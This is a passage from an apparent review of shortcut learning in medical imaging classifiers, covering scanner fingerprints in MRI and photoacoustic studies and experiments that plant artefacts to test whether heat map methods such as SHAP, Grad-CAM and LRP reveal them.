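Accuracy usually fell when a classifier was tested on scans from another manufacturer, though not for the classifier trained on GE scans in the first phase. As with the retinal cameras in Yang and colleagues' test, these drops are not evidence of a shortcut, because each classifier had trained on scans from only one manufacturer.

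The Parkinson's results in the same study look more like a shortcut. The same classifier design reached 88% on GE scans and 82% on Philips scans, but only 71% on Siemens scans. The Parkinson's collection had few healthy people scanned on GE or Philips machines, so the researchers added many from the Alzheimer's study. They added only a few to the Siemens group, which they mention as a possible reason for the gap.

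The healthy people borrowed from another study were about 75 years old on average, and the people with Parkinson's were about 62. A classifier could have done well by recognising older brains or scans from the other study. The COVID-19 data sets whose positive and negative X-rays came from different sources had a similar problem. The GE classifier's accuracy dropped to 63% on scans from the other two manufacturers, so much of what it had learned did not carry over. Kushol and colleagues did not test which learned features failed to carry over.

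They also tried to remove the manufacturer's effect with ComBat, a statistical method that adjusts measurements from different sites to make them comparable. They applied it to every point in the scan. This rarely improved accuracy and often reduced it. For the GE classifier in the first phase, accuracy on the other manufacturers' scans fell from 86% to 76%. The adjusted scans looked much like the originals but had lost some fine detail in the outer layer of the brain.

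### Two photoacoustic machines of the same model

Buying every scanner from one company would not solve the problem either. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four scanners of the same model, the MSOT Acuity Echo, in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* and found that each had its own fingerprint.

A photoacoustic machine sends short laser pulses into the body. The tissue absorbs the light and gives off ultrasound. A curved row of 256 sensors picks up the ultrasound, and software turns the signals into an image. Blood absorbs different wavelengths of light depending on how much oxygen it carries, so imaging at several wavelengths also gives information about oxygen levels.

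The researchers put the probes of three machines in a water tank so that no patient could affect the comparison. The machines differed in the signal from the membrane covering the probe, the background noise of their sensors and the energy of their lasers at each wavelength.

Two of the four machines had scanned patients, and the machines' faults were visible in the images. In machine 1, electrical interference left faint rings, and four broken sensors left streaks. In machine 2, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early, which left different streaks.

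Bender and colleagues tried to remove these faults. They realigned the early sensors, filtered out some interference, averaged eight frames at a time, filled in the broken sensors' signals using neighbouring sensors, and moved the skin to the same depth in every image. The images from the two machines then looked much more alike. They measured the remaining difference with a score that is 0 when the main variation between images is unrelated to a label and 1 when it matches the label completely. For the machine, the score fell from 0.440 to 0.189. For the disease, it was 0.045 before the corrections and 0.043 afterwards, so even the corrected images varied more with the machine than with the patient's health.

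Networks could still tell the two machines apart perfectly in a test on 64 people. To locate the trace, the researchers repeated the training on smaller and smaller pieces of the image. Cutting away everything above the skin made no difference. With random squares of tissue 3 millimetres wide, about 1% of the image, the AUROC was 0.98 using all the wavelengths and 0.74 using only one.

### How the fingerprint affected diagnosis

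The patients in this study had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that reduces blood flow to the legs. The data covered 153 patients and 142 healthy volunteers, and roughly half of the people scanned on each machine had the disease. The researchers could therefore create any link they wanted between machine and disease by choosing who went into the training set. They measured its strength with the phi coefficient:

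φ = (D₁ × H₂ − D₂ × H₁) / √(N₁ × N₂ × D × H)

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of people with the disease scanned on machines 1 and 2, H₁ and H₂ are the numbers of healthy people, and N₁ and N₂ are the totals for each machine. D is the total number of people with the disease, and H is the total number of healthy people. If the disease is equally common among the people scanned on each machine, φ is 0. If one machine scanned all the patients and the other scanned all the healthy people, φ is 1 or −1.

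Every training set had 96 people, 48 from each machine, and half of them had the disease. At a strength of 0.5, 36 people on one machine had the disease, compared with 12 on the other. At 0.25, the numbers were 30 and 18.

The researchers then tested all the classifiers on the same test set, which had equal numbers of sick and healthy people from each machine. They didn't need to collect new patients for every possible link, because they could weight some groups more than others. For example, a classifier that catches 90% of patients on machine 1 and 50% on machine 2 would catch 70% overall if the patients were evenly divided between the machines, 80% if three quarters were on machine 1, and 60% if three quarters were on machine 2.

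The classifier trained without a link between machine and disease had an AUROC of about 0.77, and its results stayed stable however the test set was weighted. The classifier trained with a link of strength 0.5 did well only when the test set had a link at least as strong in the same direction. It tended to classify people as sick if their images came from one machine and healthy if they came from the other. When the link in training was complete, the predictions depended only on the machine.

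Some bias was already apparent at 0.25, an imbalance of 30 to 18. That is not unusual in a small study, and Bender and colleagues warn that it could arise by chance. They think the classifiers relied so readily on the shortcut because the machine was much easier to recognise than the disease. The effect might be weaker where the disease is easier to detect.

The two machines that scanned patients were also different versions of the same device, only one of which had European approval. Part of the fingerprint may therefore come from a design change, and the experiment would need repeating with two machines of the same version. The bias appeared again with another type of network.

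Even in the classifier trained on data with no link between machine and disease, the early layers held more information about the machine than about the disease. This had no noticeable effect on the classifier's predictions, so it is another example of a network that encodes a trace without depending on it.

### One machine that changes over time

Bender and colleagues warn that device traces may affect even a study that uses only one machine, because those traces can change over time. Sensors wear out, the membrane ages, and engineers repair parts or update the software. These changes become a problem if researchers enrol the groups one after another.

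Suppose a hospital scans 50 healthy volunteers in spring and 50 patients in autumn, and a sensor fails in July. Every patient's image then has a streak that no volunteer's image has. A classifier could separate the groups by the streak alone, and testing it on a random split of the images would not reveal this. Comparing manufacturers or hospitals would not help either, since all the images come from one manufacturer's device at one hospital.

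The researchers did not test this risk, but it follows from their results with two machines, because the classifier cannot distinguish the fingerprints of two machines from those of one machine at different times. Scanning patients and volunteers during the same months would remove the link between scan date and group.

### Traces with and without a location

A heat map is most useful when the artefact is an object, such as ink, a ruler or a dark corner, because the reader can name what is highlighted. The highlight may still be wrong, but a researcher can easily check it by removing the object and running the classifier again.

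A difference in stain has no separate location for a heat map to mark. Haematoxylin mainly colours cell nuclei, so a classifier that used stain strength to recognise a hospital would probably produce a heat map with bright nuclei, as would a classifier that detected cancer. Similarly, if a classifier used the contrast between grey and white matter to recognise an MRI scanner, its heat map might highlight the folds of the brain, and a doctor could mistake this for a sign of shrinkage.

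The photoacoustic fingerprint falls between these cases. Part of it has a shape, which Bender and colleagues found with heat maps. They used HiResCAM, a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of by an average over the grid, which avoids the misplaced highlights that averaging can cause. For the classifier trained without a link, the maps mostly marked the middle of the image, where differences in the tissue were likely. As the link became stronger, the highlights moved towards deep tissue, where there is more noise, and towards the area above the skin. When the link was complete, the maps showed an arc that matched the electrical interference in machine 1. The researchers took this as a sign that their corrections had not fully removed the interference.

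The researchers averaged the heat maps over the whole test set, compared them with maps from a classifier that had no shortcut, and knew what the interference looked like. A doctor looking at a single patient's map would have none of these advantages and could easily mistake a highlight in deep tissue for a sign of poor blood flow.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this objection. Most researchers who use heat maps to look for shortcuts inspect them one image at a time, which assumes that a person would recognise the shortcut on seeing it. Networks can identify someone's sex from a brain scan, for example, but doctors generally can't say which features reveal it.

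Networks could also identify the machine from small squares of tissue almost anywhere in the image, so the arc can't have been the only trace of it. The same test would be worth running before interpreting a heat map. If a network can identify the scanner from a random 3-millimetre square, covering the highlighted area will not remove the trace.

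## Experiments that plant an artefact to see whether heat maps find it

Bender and colleagues recognised the arc on their heat maps because they already knew what the electrical interference in machine 1 looked like. For most real artefacts, researchers don't know what to look for or whether the classifier uses them.

Researchers can test whether heat maps find an artefact by adding one on purpose. For example, they paste a hospital tag onto a chosen share of the diseased X-rays but not onto the healthy ones. They train a classifier on these images, check that its predictions depend on the tag, and measure how strongly the heat maps highlight it. Ideally, they also test a classifier trained on images without the tag, because its heat maps should not highlight the tag.

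### Checking that the classifier uses the artefact

A classifier may ignore a planted tag. An enlarged heart is visible with or without a tag, and if a classifier judges only the heart, a correct heat map will not mark the tag. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier experiment with photographs of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. A classifier trained on those photographs could also do well from the animal alone, so a map that marked the animal might have been correct, although the experimenters had expected a correct map to mark only the background.

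Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making the real image content useless for predicting the label. They keep each image's label with probability r and otherwise swap it, so a classifier that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5 the labels are random, and that limit is 50%. They then add the artefact only to images whose new label is positive. A classifier that gets more than 95% of the test images right must rely on the artefact for nearly all of its success.

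This is a strong guarantee, but the resulting classifier is unusual, since a real one normally also learns something about the disease. In the X-ray studies below, researchers kept the true labels and checked for reliance on the artefact by comparing the classifier's predictions for the same image with and without it.

### Three artefacts on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They planted three artefacts modelled on real ones: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the equipment can cause, and a slanted shape that hides part of the lower image. For each artefact, they trained separate classifiers with it on 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images and on none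 of the negative images.

The artefact appeared in the same proportion of test images as training images, and the AUROC rose with that proportion, reaching almost 1 at 100%.

The researchers compared six kinds of heat map. They used five to explain a standard network: Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP, guided backpropagation and Gifsplanation. Guided backpropagation is a version of the plain gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network. Gifsplanation uses an image generator to alter the X-ray towards the opposite diagnosis and shows what changes. The sixth came from Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a heat map as part of its calculation.

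Sun and colleagues scored the maps with two measures. One, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that rank in the top 10% of the heat map. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels and the tag covers 1,000 of them. If 600 of those are among the 10,000 highest-scoring pixels, the sensitivity is 0.6. Highlights elsewhere don't lower the score, because the classifier may be using the heart as well. A map of random scores would get about 0.1. An artefact that covered 20,000 pixels couldn't score above 0.5, because only half of it would fit in the top 10%.

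The other measure is the normalised cross-correlation between the heat maps of the same image with and without the artefact. A high value means that the two maps have nearly the same pattern. If the artefact has changed the prediction, the maps should differ, so a good method should have a low value. However, the measure does not capture where the maps differ, and a method that only marks edges would also produce a different map once the tag added edges.

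SHAP detected the tag extremely well but the bright lines poorly. The researchers think this is because SHAP scores patches of the image, and a small tag is likely to fit inside one patch, whereas a thin line crosses many patches that mostly show lung or bone. Attri-Net had the best balance across all three artefacts, and in their examples it was the only method that marked the bright lines in a way a person could interpret. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the classifier had trained on images with the artefact.

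Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding this kind of fault. However, they scored at most 100 images per test, and only images whose predicted class changed when they added or removed the artefact. Requiring a class change ensures that the artefact mattered for every scored image, but it also selects the images where it mattered most. If a tag raised a score from 0.55 to 0.95, the prediction would be positive both times and the image would not be scored. For some classifiers trained with the artefact on every positive image, no predictions changed class, so those results are missing.

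The filter also complicates the comparison with classifiers trained without the artefact. If adding the artefact flips a prediction, it has affected the classifier, even one that never learned to link it with the disease. For example, the slanted shape might hide part of the heart. Highlighting the artefact would then be correct, although Sun and colleagues expect a perfect method to have a sensitivity of 0 for these classifiers. Guided backpropagation's similar results for both kinds of classifier are therefore weaker evidence against it than they appear.

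### A classifier with a built-in heat map

Attri-Net makes its prediction from its own heat map. For each disease, an image generator produces a map of how the X-ray would have to change to look like the opposite diagnosis. A simple formula then turns this map into a score:

p = σ(Σ wᵢⱼ × mᵢⱼ)

Here mᵢⱼ is the average value of the map in one block of the image, wᵢⱼ is a weight learned in training, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a version with images of 320 by 320 pixels and blocks of 32 by 32, so the prediction depends on 100 block averages. Multiplying each average by its weight gives that block's exact contribution to the total.

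Only the formula is transparent. The generator is a neural network that processes the whole X-ray, so in principle it could detect a tag in the corner and respond by changing its map over the heart. The final heat map would then accurately show which blocks determined the score without showing that the tag was the reason.

Comparing Attri-Net with SHAP also means comparing two different classifiers. On X-rays with an artefact, SHAP tended to mark only the artefact, while Attri-Net also marked signs of an enlarged heart. Sun and colleagues suggest that the heat maps may differ because the two classifiers made their decisions differently.

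The 2024 paper measured how much of the total score fell inside the outlines experts had drawn around the disease. On CheXpert, it was 21% for Attri-Net and 22% for SHAP. Training Attri-Net to keep its map within rough outlines of the usual disease area raised its share to 40%, while the AUROC fell from 0.873 to 0.848. The paper suggests that some of the original version's performance may have come from features unrelated to the disease.

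### Users who don't know what to look for

Sun and colleagues knew where their artefacts were and measured the heat maps at those pixels, but a developer checking a classifier for a hospital usually has no list of artefacts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed the experiments in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* around this situation.

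The experiments used hand X-rays, which a classifier sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays, which it sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs. The planted artefacts were a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background that people would find hard to notice. Each artefact appeared with only one label. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag was on images from the pre-puberty stage.

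To test whether a classifier relied on an artefact, the researchers added the artefact to images that lacked it and that the classifier had not given the artefact's label. They counted the classifier as relying on the artefact if more than 85% of these images switched to that label, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three artefacts.

They then compared pairs of heat maps using the structural similarity index, a measure of how alike two pictures look. As a rough guide, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Some comparisons used an ideal map that marks only the artefact. SmoothGrad, one of the four methods they tested, adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their plain gradients. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

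| Heat maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that relies on the tag, image with tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal classifier, image with tag, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both classifiers against each other, image with tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Both classifiers against each other, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

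The top row shows that every method marked the tag when the classifier relied on it. The second row shows false alarms, where the maps resembled the ideal map even though the classifier did not rely on the tag. The plain gradient scored 0.65 with reliance and 0.56 without. On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 with reliance and 0.48 without, so its resemblance to the ideal map is almost no evidence of whether the classifier used the tag.

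Part of this resemblance may come from how similarity is measured. The ideal map is blank except for the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues describe the heat maps for the hand X-rays as quite faint. Two nearly blank images can score as similar whatever features the classifier uses.

The blurred background was much harder to detect. Even when the classifier relied on it, the heat maps' similarity to the ideal map was 0.13 to 0.21 for hands and 0.13 to 0.31 for knees, so knowing about the blur would not have helped much.

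The bottom row of the table covers the case where a developer looks only at images without the tag. If the two classifiers produce similar maps for these images, the developer can't tell from the maps that one classifier is faulty. Guided backpropagation clearly fails this test, with a similarity of 0.75. For the other three methods, the similarity is weak by the researchers' own guide, so the maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown artefact. They may be right, because a developer normally has only one classifier's maps and no sound classifier to compare them with. The maps from two sound classifiers might also differ this much if their training started from different random values.

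The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge a dog breed classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a classifier that relied on an artefact, the median was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw SmoothGrad heat maps. Both medians were the same whether or not participants knew that there might be artefacts. The heat maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier.

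Only the group that knew about the possible artefacts and saw concept scores had a median of 2. Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction responds to a feature that the user has specified with example images, so someone has to think of the artefact before they can ask for its score. The study is also weak evidence about radiologists, who would be looking at X-rays in their own field and might know what a hospital's tags look like.

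Adebayo and colleagues recommend heat maps for a visible artefact that the developer already suspects, as long as the image contains the artefact and the map explains the label that goes with it. In their hand X-rays, that means a map for the pre-puberty label on an image with the tag. A map for another stage of development, or for an image without the tag, might not show that the model relies on the tag.

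### Information that people may not be able to see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that heat maps do contain information about unknown artefacts, even if people can't read it. They replaced the human user with a second network, which predicts from a heat map whether the classifier behind it relies on an artefact. The score is this second network's accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, so unlike the similarity index, the score has a clear baseline.

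For each artefact, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 on clean images. They trained the second network on the heat maps of 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 60. They used two non-medical image sets, one of flat shapes such as hearts and ovals and the other of three-dimensional objects. The artefacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table gives the accuracy for integrated gradients, both over all test images and for the least promising ones, which had no artefact and belonged to a class that never appeared with it.

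| Artefact | Flat shapes, all | Flat shapes, least promising | 3D objects, all | 3D objects, least promising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

For three-dimensional objects, a heat map of an ordinary image with no artefact in it was enough to identify a faulty classifier almost every time. Cardozo and colleagues say that these maps show nothing obvious that a person could use.

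The second network had a large advantage over any human user because it was trained on labelled heat maps from 140 classifiers, half of which relied on the artefact in question. In that sense, the artefact was already known. To copy the procedure, a hospital would have to choose an artefact, plant it and train a large set of classifiers, and the results would apply only to that artefact. If the hospital already suspects a particular tag, it would be much easier to add the tag to some images and rerun its own classifier.

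It is also unclear whether the second network detected reliance on the artefact or only exposure to it during training. The sound classifiers were trained on clean images and the faulty ones on altered images, so either could explain the differences between their heat maps. A useful control would be a third set of classifiers, trained on images where the artefact was equally common in every class. If the second network classified those as faulty too, it would be detecting exposure.

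Cardozo and colleagues' criticism of the similarity measures is easier to accept. They constructed ideal heat maps for a toy problem and compared them with maps of pure noise. Similarity to the correct answer was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, so the measure barely separated the two. Their own score was 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity below 0.001 between two random images. The same index can evidently fall anywhere from near 0 to near 1 for noise, depending on the pictures and settings, so the rough guide of weak, moderate and high may not carry over from one experiment to another.

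### Why the verdicts differ

The teams disagree partly because they tested different methods. Adebayo and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods in their heat map experiments, so their results don't contradict what Sun and colleagues found for SHAP and Attri-Net. Both teams tested guided backpropagation, and their findings on it are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues found that, of their four methods, it was the best at marking a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms.

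The size and visibility of the artefact also matter. Zhou and colleagues tested five methods on bird photographs with watermarks, blur, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Because their labels were random, nearly all of the heat map's score should have fallen on the altered pixels, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its score on the altered area when that area covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. SHAP also did best among the methods that Sun and colleagues applied to a standard network.

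SHAP's results also varied a lot between artefacts. As the classifiers improved during training and relied more on the artefact, SHAP's share rose steadily for watermarks, but the trend was faint or noisy for other artefacts and methods. SHAP also marked large watermarks more strongly than small ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that a practical tool should do the opposite, because people need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

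Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same heat map. Suppose a heat map has 10,000 pixels, of which 200 along the edge of the heart score 1.0, the 100 pixels of a tag score 0.5, and the rest score 0.1. The highest value is on the heart, so a test that uses only the peak would miss the tag. All of the tag is in the top 10% of pixels, so Sun and colleagues' measure would give the maximum of 1. Zhou and colleagues use the tag's share of the total score, which is only 4%.

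This may help to explain the very good results in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which uses the heat map's peak. A classifier trained on car photographs with a white square added in the corner got 98.0% of test images right with the square and 63.0% without it. When the square was present, the peak fell on it in 96% of images for a pixel-by-pixel saliency map and in 100% for Grad-CAM. For a classifier trained without the square, the peak never fell there. Those maps could still have given the square a moderate score, which the similarity index might register as a false alarm.

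The textbook also tested images without the square, like those in the bottom row of Adebayo and colleagues' table. Grad-CAM's peak still fell on the empty corner in 92% of them, and the saliency map's peak did in 56%. A developer who didn't know about the square might well wonder why a vehicle classifier's heat map peaked in an empty corner. But the square was always in the same place, which probably makes its absence easier to show. Zhou and colleagues found that heat maps often marked the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

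In these experiments, "unknown" can mean that the user has no particular artefact in mind but sees images that contain it, as a developer would if most of the diseased X-rays had a tag. A bright highlight on the tag could then be enough to raise suspicion. "Unknown" can also mean that none of the images the user inspects contain the artefact, which is a much harder test. Most of Sun and colleagues' results come from the easier situation, and the researchers also knew which pixels to measure.

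Software might identify possible artefacts by cutting each image into segments and testing each one. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, the method picked out the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of their examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone relies on a heat map. The developer trains a classifier that is certain to use a planted artefact, then checks that the chosen method marks the artefact. Given the false alarms on hand and knee X-rays, it would make sense to repeat the test with a classifier that does not use the artefact. Clark and colleagues later showed with watermarks that a method can pass the first test because it marks anything conspicuous.

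### Planted artefacts in newer medical studies

Some more recent studies plant artefacts in medical images but rely less on heat maps of the diagnosis to find them. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* plants the noise and squares from the first section in skin images and chest X-rays, with the squares in either a fixed or a varying place. The artefact is associated with one class in the training images but is equally common in both classes in the test images, so a classifier that relies on it will make more mistakes there.

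*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) studies both planted and naturally occurring artefacts in four medical data sets. The researchers start with a few images known to contain an artefact and find the pattern in the network's internal values that distinguishes them from other images. They can then draw a heat map for that pattern instead of for the diagnosis, which outlines a ruler, a plaster or a pacemaker. The map shows where the artefact is but doesn't measure how much it affects the prediction. They draw these maps only for artefacts that have a specific location in the image, which excludes slight brightness shifts between scanners.

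Methods that examine a classifier's internal patterns can also produce false alarms. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) added the look of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in the training data. They examined the classifier trained without any lenses, using test sets in which the link between lens and melanoma varied in strength. This classifier could not have learned to rely on the lens, yet a linear probe, which measures how well the artefact can be predicted from the internal values, gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance among the features on the researchers' list. This share rose as the link between lens and melanoma in the test set became stronger.

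The test images caused this error. If most melanomas in a test set have a lens, a pattern that detects melanoma will also detect most of the lenses. This may be why Adebayo and colleagues found few false alarms with concept scores, while Rane and colleagues found many with related methods. In the skin images used for the check, the researchers had deliberately linked the artefact to the disease.

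Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, considers all the listed features together. It divides the variation in a layer's internal values among the artefacts, the diagnosis and an unexplained remainder. Where two features could explain the same variation, ICON credits the one that contributes more. It gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers of the classifier trained without it. Across the ten classifiers, the lens's importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43% as more of the training melanomas contained a lens.

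ICON also traced information about the lens through the layers of two classifiers, a sound one and one trained with lenses on 40% of the melanomas. The early layers of both contained this information, since the lens was visible in the test images. The sound classifier filtered it out before the last few layers, whereas the other kept it through to the output.

The user still has to list the possible artefacts and supply images labelled for each one. An artefact missing from the list can only add to the unexplained remainder, which may also contain real signs of disease or features too complex for the method to capture. A large remainder may mean the list is incomplete, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

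## Experiments on heat maps that highlight artefacts the classifier does not use

Most experiments with planted artefacts start from a classifier that relies on the artefact and check whether the heat map marks it. Adebayo and colleagues also recorded false alarms, in which heat maps of X-rays marked a tag that the classifier did not rely on. Clark and colleagues focused their whole study on possible false alarms. They gave some classifiers a reason to use an artefact and others none, then compared the heat maps for the same test images.

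### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The researchers collected 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained three kinds of classifier to tell them apart. For the shortcut classifiers, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a watermark, and these classifiers came to rely on it, as the first section described. For the balanced classifiers, half of the photographs of each animal had the watermark, and for the clean classifiers, none did. The watermark was a pale, translucent logo with a line of text near the top of the picture, and it covered about 12% of the pixels.

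Clark and colleagues made heat maps with five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP by averaging gradients at random points between a reference image and the input image. Deconvolution, which is similar to guided backpropagation, passes signals backwards through the network and keeps only the positive ones.

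They then ignored the scores' plus and minus signs and divided the average pixel score in the watermark's area by the average pixel score in the whole picture. A result of 1 means the two averages were equal, and 2 means the watermark's area scored twice the average. The table gives the results for cats, and those for dogs were similar.

| Method | Shortcut classifiers | Balanced classifiers | Clean classifiers | Shortcut classifiers, same pictures without the watermark |
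|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |

Every method marked the watermark for every kind of classifier, and most strongly for the clean classifiers, which were trained on pictures without it. Clark and colleagues also ran a simple edge-detection filter on the pictures, with no classifier involved. The filter gave the watermark a value of 1.79, about the same as most of the methods gave it for the balanced classifiers.

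Across all three kinds of classifier, whether the test picture had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method. Whether the classifier had trained on the 80/20 pictures or the balanced ones explained only 2% to 3%.

Clark and colleagues had considered several explanations beforehand. The shortcut classifiers should have stood out if the maps followed information about the label, and the balanced classifiers should have scored well above the clean ones if the maps mainly followed suppressors, but neither happened. Novelty might explain why the clean classifiers scored highest, but not why classifiers trained on thousands of watermarks also scored high. The researchers conclude that the maps mostly follow salience, meaning how much a feature stands out through its brightness or contrast.

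### Storing bright pixels as small numbers

The watermark was bright and had sharp edges, and either property could have caused the high scores. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pixel values reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest and 1 for the darkest. The pictures had the same content and equally sharp edges, and newly trained classifiers did about as well as before, but the pale watermark now consisted of small numbers.

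With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the area's score, even for the shortcut classifiers that depended on it. With integrated gradients, the score also fell for the shortcut and balanced classifiers but did not visibly change for the clean ones. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance. Clark and colleagues think these two methods respond mainly to edges.

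The reversal is consistent with the attribution methods' formulas. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP both used an all-zero reference image, so reversing the pixel values has the same effect as replacing a black reference with a white one. LRP-ε also treats zero as a reference. Part of the watermark result may therefore come from the software's default reference, and a better reference might reduce it.

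Reversing the values wouldn't help with an overexposed retina, because the clipped pixels would then match the zero reference and always score zero.

### Brighter and darker photographs

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures instead of adding an object. It used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with each pixel stored as values for hue, lightness and colour saturation. The shortcut classifiers were trained on the darkened animals and brightened vehicles described in the first section, and came to rely on brightness.

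In these training pictures, darkness predicted "animal" as well as brightness predicted "vehicle". A heat map that reflected these clues should therefore have given lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures. Instead, four of the five methods gave it more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones. This happened with the shortcut classifiers, with balanced classifiers trained with both changes equally often on animals and vehicles, and with classifiers trained with neither change.

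Deconvolution was the exception, because its maps gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and did so only for the shortcut classifiers. A useful map should show this difference, but deconvolution also marked the watermark whether or not the classifier relied on it.

This experiment is closer to oversaturation than the work on watermarks is, because overexposure brightens part of a photograph without adding lettering. It suggests that four common methods will give a bright image feature more importance even if the classifier trained only on well-exposed pictures. It is still indirect evidence about a clipped spot in a retinal photograph, because the brightening covered the whole picture and stayed within the range the file can store. The researchers also measured how much importance the methods gave to lightness, not to any particular place.

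### Limits of the watermark result

The data support a weaker claim than Clark and colleagues' statement that the attributions are "largely independent of the actual model". The 2% to 3% comes from all the test pictures, including those without a watermark, where training had little to change. For watermarked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply a figure of roughly 10% to 20%, depending on the method. The difference between shortcut and balanced classifiers is also statistically very reliable, but it is too small to see without comparing both kinds, and a developer normally has only one.

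Ignoring the signs of the scores may have hidden part of the difference between the classifiers. For example, if ten watermark pixels each score +0.1 for "dog" in one classifier, while in another five score +0.1 and five score −0.1, the absolute scores add up to 1.0 in both. The signed scores add up to 1.0 in the first and 0 in the second, so the watermark pixels favour "dog" overall only in the first. It is not known whether signed scores would have separated the real classifiers.

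The clean classifiers are also a poor example of classifiers that ignore an artefact. Their AUROC was 0.85 when the watermark appeared in varying places on half of the test pictures, compared with 0.90 on pictures without watermarks. The watermark evidently changed some of their scores, perhaps because it hid part of the animal or looked unfamiliar, so highlighting it may have been partly correct. The balanced classifiers provide better evidence of false alarms, since their AUROC barely changed (0.88 and 0.89).

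All the networks were small, with three convolutional layers, and the methods ran at their default settings. Clark and colleagues justify the defaults by arguing that tuning a method requires knowing what the right map looks like, which users don't know in practice. They did not test Grad-CAM or LIME.

The watermark was also a fairly weak shortcut. A classifier that used only the watermark would reach an AUROC of 0.80 on the 80/20 pictures, and classifiers could also learn from the animals. This may help explain why heat maps did much better in the textbook experiment with a white square on car photographs, although that experiment also used a different measure.

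### Why attribution methods mark suppressors

A watermark that is equally common on cats and dogs does not help to tell them apart, but it does change the pixels underneath. A good classifier may learn to subtract it, which makes it a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that many attribution methods are bound to mark suppressors. The argument is older than the watermark experiment and does not depend on brightness. (Haufe, Wilming and Clark worked on both papers, so the two lines of criticism come from overlapping teams.)

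In the retinal example from the first section, a classifier can cancel the effect of the flash by subtracting the reading for plain retina from the reading for a suspicious patch.

| Photograph | Suspicious patch | Plain retina | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak flash, no exudate | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Weak flash, exudate | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| Strong flash, no exudate | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Strong flash, exudate | 200 | 160 | 40 |

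The difference between the patch and plain retina gives the right answer every time. The classifier computes it by giving the patch a weight of 1 and plain retina a weight of −1. In the last photograph, gradient times input scores them at 200 and −160, so a map of absolute values would show healthy retina almost as brightly as the lesion. A doctor could easily conclude that the classifier was using the wrong part of the image.

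Suppose a developer reaches the same conclusion and makes the classifier ignore plain retina. A patch with a reading of 120 is still healthy and one with a reading of 200 still contains an exudate, but a reading of 160 could mean either. If the four kinds of photograph are equally common, the classifier has to guess on half of them, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

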